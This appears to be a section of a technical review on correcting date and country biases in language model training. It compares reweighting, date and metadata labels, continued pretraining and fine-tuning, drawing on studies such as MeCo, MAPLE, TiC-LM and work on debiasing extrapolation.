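Changing the proportions of existing training text alters P(era | question), the probability of each era in the mixture equation, when the question gives no clue to its era. Labelling the text with its date or place leaves the proportions unchanged and teaches the model to respond to a stated date or place. Neither method adds information about an era or country that the text hardly covers, so filling that gap requires new text.

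### Reweighting

To reweight a corpus, a developer sets a target share for each group of documents and calculates

weight = target share ÷ actual share

Suppose 90% of the documents come from one country and 10% from another, and the developer wants half the training examples to come from each. The weights are 0.5 ÷ 0.9 = 0.56 and 0.5 ÷ 0.1 = 5, so training uses each document from the smaller group nine times as often as one from the larger group.

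This evens out the shares but makes the corpus less varied. Survey statisticians measure the loss by the effective sample size:

effective sample size = (Σw)² ÷ Σw²

where w is the weight of each document and Σ means the sum over all documents. With 100 documents, the weights add up to 100 and their squares add up to about 278, so the effective sample size is 10,000 ÷ 278 = 36. An average estimated from the reweighted documents is only about as precise as one from 36 equally weighted documents. Training a language model isn't the same as estimating an average, so the 36% is a rough guide. It does show that a partial correction is much cheaper. Moving from 90/10 to 75/25 leaves an effective sample of 80%.

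In a training run of fixed length, a weight of 5 means the model reads each scarce document about five times. It learns less from each repeat and may start to memorise the wording. Repetition also magnifies the peculiarities of the few documents available. Al Ghussin and colleagues found that some regional groups depend on a single website, so reweighting those groups would mostly amplify that publisher.

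Changing the mix only near the end of training would require less repetition. If the developer keeps the 90/10 mix for the first 90% of training and switches to 50/50 for the rest, the model trains on 9 + 5 = 14 documents from the smaller country for every 10 available. Each appears 1.4 times on average instead of 5. A late change might still have a large effect, since van Adrichem and colleagues found that OLMo 2's verb-tense year moved when the data changed in the second stage of pretraining. It is unclear whether a model's assumptions about place would move as easily.

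#### Choosing a target

The formula doesn't say what the target should be. Three reasonable choices for English text from the United States, India and Canada lead to very different corpora:

| Target | United States | India | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal countries | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Equal people | 19% | 79% | 2% |
| Likely users | 56% | 33% | 11% |

The second row uses populations of about 340 million for the United States, 1.45 billion for India and 40 million for Canada, and the third uses the Airefs figures for ChatGPT's visitors. Weighting countries equally would give each Canadian far more influence than each Indian. Weighting people equally would probably make Indian rules the default for questions in English. Matching the likely users would keep the United States in first place, and the developer may have wanted to change that default. It would also favour countries where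 the product already works well, because people there have more reason to use it.

None of these targets would make a model answer "When does the tax year end?" correctly for every user. A model that always picks its most probable answer would still give everyone the same country's date.

The best share for each era depends on the question. Giving the three eras in the toy corpus equal shares would raise the implied inflation rate from 3.0% to 4.7%. That improves the forecast only if high inflation is more likely to return than the original shares imply. For questions about office-holders or software versions, giving old text more weight would strengthen outdated answers. A developer also can't easily reweight by the period a document describes, since most web corpora record only crawl dates.

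### Experiments that change the mixture

Thomas and colleagues pretrained models on either all FineWeb text up to a given date or only the last five years of it, then measured how well each model predicted text from the following year. The models trained only on recent text usually did better on web pages and medical research, but had no clear advantage on scientific preprints. Thomas and colleagues advise developers to sample older documents less often but not to discard them.

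They also found that the choice of test matters. Testing on the latest year's text identified the better of the two training sets in 97% of cases. For web pages, testing on five-year-old text did so in only 51% of cases, which is about chance.

*TiC-LM* pretrained a 3-billion-parameter model on web text from May 2013 and then updated it with text from each of 113 later crawls. One version learned only from the newest crawl at each update. Another learned from equal shares of every crawl so far, which is the equal-eras target. Compared with using only new text, equal shares lowered perplexity on answers about mathematics by about 5% but raised it on documentation for the PyTorch library by about 13%. Mathematics changes slowly, whereas many of the older crawls predate PyTorch.

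Training only on new text left perplexity on older web pages roughly 9% higher than for a model trained on all the crawls together. Splitting each update evenly between new and old text, while gradually reducing the size of the training steps, removed nearly all of that gap. On general web text, this method roughly matched a series of models retrained from scratch every two years, with 62% less computation.

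*Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) compares two ways of adding English to multilingual training data. When English replaced other text, predictions in the other languages stayed about as good until English reached roughly 40% of the mix, and then got worse. When the researchers added English without removing anything, predictions in the other languages did not get worse.

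This suggests that how well a model handles a language depends more on the amount of training text in that language than on its share of the total. The share might still affect the model's default assumptions. Extra English text, for example, could leave a model's Korean intact but make it more likely to mention the United States in a Korean answer. The experiment measured only prediction error, so it can't show whether this happens.

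None of these mixture experiments tested economic or political expectations. Waight and colleagues did change a model's political answers by adding scripted news. Their result shows that text can create a skew, but not that rebalancing a large corpus would remove one.

### Date labels

The current approach to labeling training text with dates goes back to Dhingra, Cole and colleagues (2021), in *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases*. They further trained T5, a Google model with about 740 million parameters, to fill in missing names and dates in news articles, using a million articles from each year from 2010 to 2018. For one version of the model, they put a prefix such as "year: 2014" before each passage, and for another they used the same passages without the prefix.

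The version without dates tended to give whichever name was most prominent over the whole period. For the head of the British government in 2011, it gave Theresa May, who took office in 2016. The version with dates correctly gave David Cameron.

Average gains were smaller than this example suggests. On facts that change over time, the dated version scored 29.6 out of 100 for word overlap with the right answer for 2010–2018, compared with 28.1 for the undated version. For 2019 and 2020, which neither version had trained on, the dated version scored 22.2 against 19.8. The largest model tested, with 11 billion parameters, gained about 2 points overall, and the smallest gained nothing. Only the dated version received the year as an input, so these gains combine the effect of training on date labels with that of having the date when answering.

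Date labels also made the model easier to update. When Dhingra and colleagues added articles from 2019, the undated version got worse on earlier years, while the dated version hardly did as long as new articles made up no more than 60% of the update. With an even mix of old and new articles, the dated version performed as well after 10,000 training steps as a model retrained for 300,000.

One of their tests comes close to measuring expectations. They moved the year in the question from 2019 towards 2029 and recorded the model's confidence in the answer that was right in 2018. The dated model lost confidence faster when the answer had already changed between 2010 and 2020, so it had apparently learned that some facts change more often than others. The questions covered jobs and sports teams, not prices or elections.

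The method depends on reliable publication dates, which web corpora often lack, and even a correct date can differ from the period an article describes.

Another option is to train a separate model for each period. Dhingra and colleagues built nine yearly versions. Together, these had nine times as many parameters as the dated model and did slightly better on news from the training years (33.4 against 32.1). They did worse on news from 2019 and 2020 (26.7 against 29.5), where only the 2018 version could be used. *TiMoE* (2025) reduces this problem by combining all the period-specific parts trained on text from no later than the date in question.

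### Labels that can be left out

A model that always sees labels in training may depend on them. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) addressed this by putting the name of each document's website, such as en.wikipedia.org, at the start of the document for the first 90% of pretraining and leaving it out for the final 10%. Their method, called MeCo, trains the model to predict only the text after the label.

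They tested a 1.6-billion-parameter model on ten general tests of knowledge and reasoning, without labels in the prompts:

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| No labels | 55.7 |
| Labels throughout | 50.3 |
| Labels on a random 90% of documents | 56.4 |
| Labels for the first 90% of training, then none | 56.7 |
| No labels, 50% more text | 56.7 |

MeCo matched the performance of ordinary training with a third less text. Each result comes from one training run, but the gain also appeared with other model sizes and two other corpora.

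Replacing each website's name with a random string gave the same average, 56.7. The benefit seems to come from showing the model which documents belong together, whatever the labels mean. Random labels can therefore make training more efficient, but they would be little use for correcting a geographic default, because a user can type "Kenya" but wouldn't know which string stood for a Kenyan newspaper.

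Labels also have to be specific. *Beyond URLs* (2025) reports that a model trained with detailed labels on 60 billion tokens matched the performance of ordinary training on 100 billion, while broad labels made no noticeable difference. Developers have begun to use the technique on large models. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes one pretrained with labels for content type, language, subject area and source. These results concern the speed and quality of training, so they don't show whether labels help a model choose between countries.

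### MAPLE

*MAPLE* (Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos, 2026) tested the effect of labels by pretraining models from scratch on English-language news from four continents. One set of models trained on articles that each began with a web address, country and continent, while the other trained on the same articles without these labels. The models had 500 million, 1 billion or 3 billion parameters, and each trained on 41.9 billion tokens.

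Their test includes 1,700 questions that don't name a country, such as which department publishes census figures. In Sri Lanka it is the Department of Census and Statistics, and in India it is the Office of the Registrar General and Census Commissioner. The model answers the same question for both countries, with the relevant country in the prompt each time. It passes if it prefers the right answer of the two in both cases:

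switch = score(answer A | country A) > score(answer B | country A), and score(answer B | country B) > score(answer A | country B)

Each answer's score is the average log-probability of its tokens. A model that always favours the Indian answer gets the question about India right but fails the pair, so a model with a strong default can't pass by luck.

Giving both sets of models the same information in the prompt isolates the effect of training on labels. The table shows how often they switched:

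| | 1 billion parameters | 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Trained without labels | 6.04% | 21.36% |
| Trained with labels | 7.78% | 24.13% |
| Gain from labels | 1.74 points | 2.77 points |

With labels, one model solved about 30 more pairs out of 1,700 and the other about 47 more. Without labels, the larger model scored 15.3 points higher than the smaller one, more than five times the gain from labels at either size. Some of that difference could come from the prompts, because the larger model received a firmer instruction not to answer for another country. Even the best result left about three-quarters of the pairs unsolved.

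Mukherjee and colleagues averaged results over five orderings of the answers, but they pretrained each model only once. Two models pretrained on identical text could also differ by a point or two, so the gains need to be replicated.

Ordinary models can switch without labels in their training data. The 3-billion-parameter base version of Qwen 2.5, which had far more training text, switched in 25.3% of pairs when the prompt gave the country. But the newer 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 base model switched in only 3.6%, so the measure may depend on the prompt's layout as well as on what a model has learned.

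*MAPLE* also reports larger improvements on outside tests, including 8.4 points on international opinion questions and 13.5 on everyday cultural knowledge for the 3-billion-parameter model. These figures compare a model that had labels during both training and use with one that never had them. They include the benefit of telling the model the country, so they can't be credited to training on labels alone.

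#### Web addresses and missing continents

Web addresses alone gave nearly all the improvement in predicting news text. Country or continent labels alone helped less, and adding them to the address changed little, partly because about 43% of the addresses already contained some kind of country code. An address also identifies the newspaper, which indicates its style and usual subjects. Mukherjee and colleagues compared the labels by perplexity, not by switching, so a plain country label might still be as good for choosing the right census office.

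Labels can't replace missing local text. When further models were trained without text from one of the four continents, their predictions got worse for that continent and for the combined test set, with or without labels. Leaving out America did the least damage, perhaps because the remaining articles covered similar subjects.

#### A test of values

In another test, using the World Values Survey, Mukherjee and colleagues asked the models to answer for particular countries and measured how far their answers were from each country's real position on a map of values. Labels reduced the average distance from 6.91 to 1.42 for the 1-billion-parameter model and from 5.79 to 2.61 for the larger one.

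This effect looks much stronger than the one in the switching results, but the models' answers were rarely closest to the country they were answering for. Averaged over all countries, their answers were near the middle of the map. Much of the improvement could come from moving towards the world average, which would reduce the distance to most countries without matching any country's values.

### Continued training on newer or local text

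Developers can also continue pretraining an existing model on the text it lacks, which costs far less than training a new one. *Curió-Edu 7B* (2025) describes this as a practical way to fill regional gaps, in this case for Portuguese.

Thomas and colleagues continued training their models on small samples of medical papers or scientific preprints from different years, then measured predictions for the following year. Papers from the latest year worked best in every medical case, but in only 12 of 18 cases for the preprints. Five-year-old papers did worse than current ones in every case.

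Better prediction of new text doesn't guarantee better performance on a task. *A Systematic Analysis on the Temporal Generalization of Language Models* (2024) compares models on social media tasks such as recognising names. Pretraining on text from the test period didn't remove the penalty for learning a task from older examples. Models with this pretraining still benefited from task examples from the test period, about as much as other models on two of the three tasks and more on the third. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) cites similar results from Luu and colleagues, who found in 2022 that continued pretraining recovered only part of the lost performance across eight tasks.

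Another problem is that local text brings its sources' views as well as local facts. A developer who wanted better coverage of China and trained on whatever text was plentiful might accidentally reproduce the effect of the scripted news.

### Correction in post-training

Another way is to train the finished assistant on examples of better answers. In the most relevant economic experiment, *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) studied extrapolation bias, the tendency to expect recent trends to continue, which earlier work had found hard to remove with prompts. Because this bias is a general forecasting habit, it is closer to an inherited prior than a missing fact would be, though it isn't an era skew.

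The researchers trained Qwen3-32B with LoRA, which freezes a model's original parameters and trains a small set of added ones, usually less than 1% of the total. They first trained it to predict artificial series of numbers. Because they had generated the series, they could calculate the best possible forecast and use it as the training answer. Before training, the model overreacted to new data in all six types of series. Afterwards, the overreaction was too small to distinguish from zero.

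They then gave the model the past 12 monthly returns of large American companies, without names or dates, and asked for the next. They estimated how strongly each forecast followed the latest return:

forecast = constant + b₁ × last month's return + b₂ × the return two months ago + …

Before fine-tuning, a return 10 points higher last month raised the forecast by about 3.9 points (b₁ = 0.394). After fine-tuning, the same difference lowered the forecast by 1.2 points (b₁ = −0.120). The fine-tuning cost a few hundred dollars.

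The correction carried over to returns from 2016 to 2024, which the model had not trained on. But it came from real returns between 2001 and 2011, so it replaced the model's old skew with a pattern from one decade of the American stock market. The change in b₁ alone also doesn't show that the forecasts became more accurate.

A similar correction for inflation would need right answers. The artificial series had a best forecast, but nobody knows the true probability that inflation in an imaginary country will exceed 5% within a decade. The developer would have to calculate it from a chosen set of countries and years, and so would again face the problem of choosing a target.

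For tasks with right answers, recent training examples seem to be more useful. Thomas and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model to classify software security flaws, using either examples from all earlier years or the same number from the latest year. Accuracy on the following year's flaws was 2.63 percentage points higher on average with the recent examples.

Correcting the skew this way needn't damage a model's other abilities. *CARE* (2025) reports very small differences on general tests after training a Llama model on people's preferences among answers to cultural questions. But *The Culture Funnel* (2026) found that a few places dominate the cultural content in both the pretraining and the fine-tuning data it examined, and that the fine-tuning data had little from South America. Post-training can also correct a model's stated answer without changing related behaviour.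 For example, OLMo 2 gave a different year but kept its old verb tenses.

### Comparing the methods

| Method | What it changes | Main cost or limit | Measured result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting by date | How much each period counts | Repeats scarce text and can strengthen outdated answers | Equal shares lowered perplexity by 5% on mathematics and raised it by 13% on PyTorch (*TiC-LM*) |
| Date labels | How well the model links facts to years | Needs reliable dates | Score on changing facts rose from 28.1 to 29.6 (Dhingra and colleagues) |
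| Source and country labels | How well the model links facts to places | Needs a new pretraining run and can't replace missing text | Switching rose from 21.36% to 24.13% at 3 billion parameters (Mukherjee and colleagues) |
| Continued training | Which text the model has seen, especially most recently | Can erase older knowledge or import a source's views | The latest papers were best in every medical test and in 12 of 18 others (Thomas and colleagues) |
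| Post-training | Answers to a particular kind of question | Cheap, but needs right answers to train on | Weight on last month's return went from 0.394 to −0.120 (Gao, Jiang and Yan) |

The results use different measures, so they don't show which method works best. A fairly small experiment could compare the effects of reweighting and date labels on models' economic expectations. Researchers would pretrain four models on one corpus of dated news, using either the original mix of years or equal shares from each year, with or without date labels. All four would finish training on some unlabelled text, as in MeCo, so that they could answer undated questions.

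If the mixture equation is right, reweighting should change the inflation rate a model gives when the question has no date. Labels should have little effect on that answer but make the answers for 1975 and 2015 differ more. The researchers could then ask all four models for a forecast based on the same figures from an imaginary country, to find out whether either method had changed the prior as well as the default.
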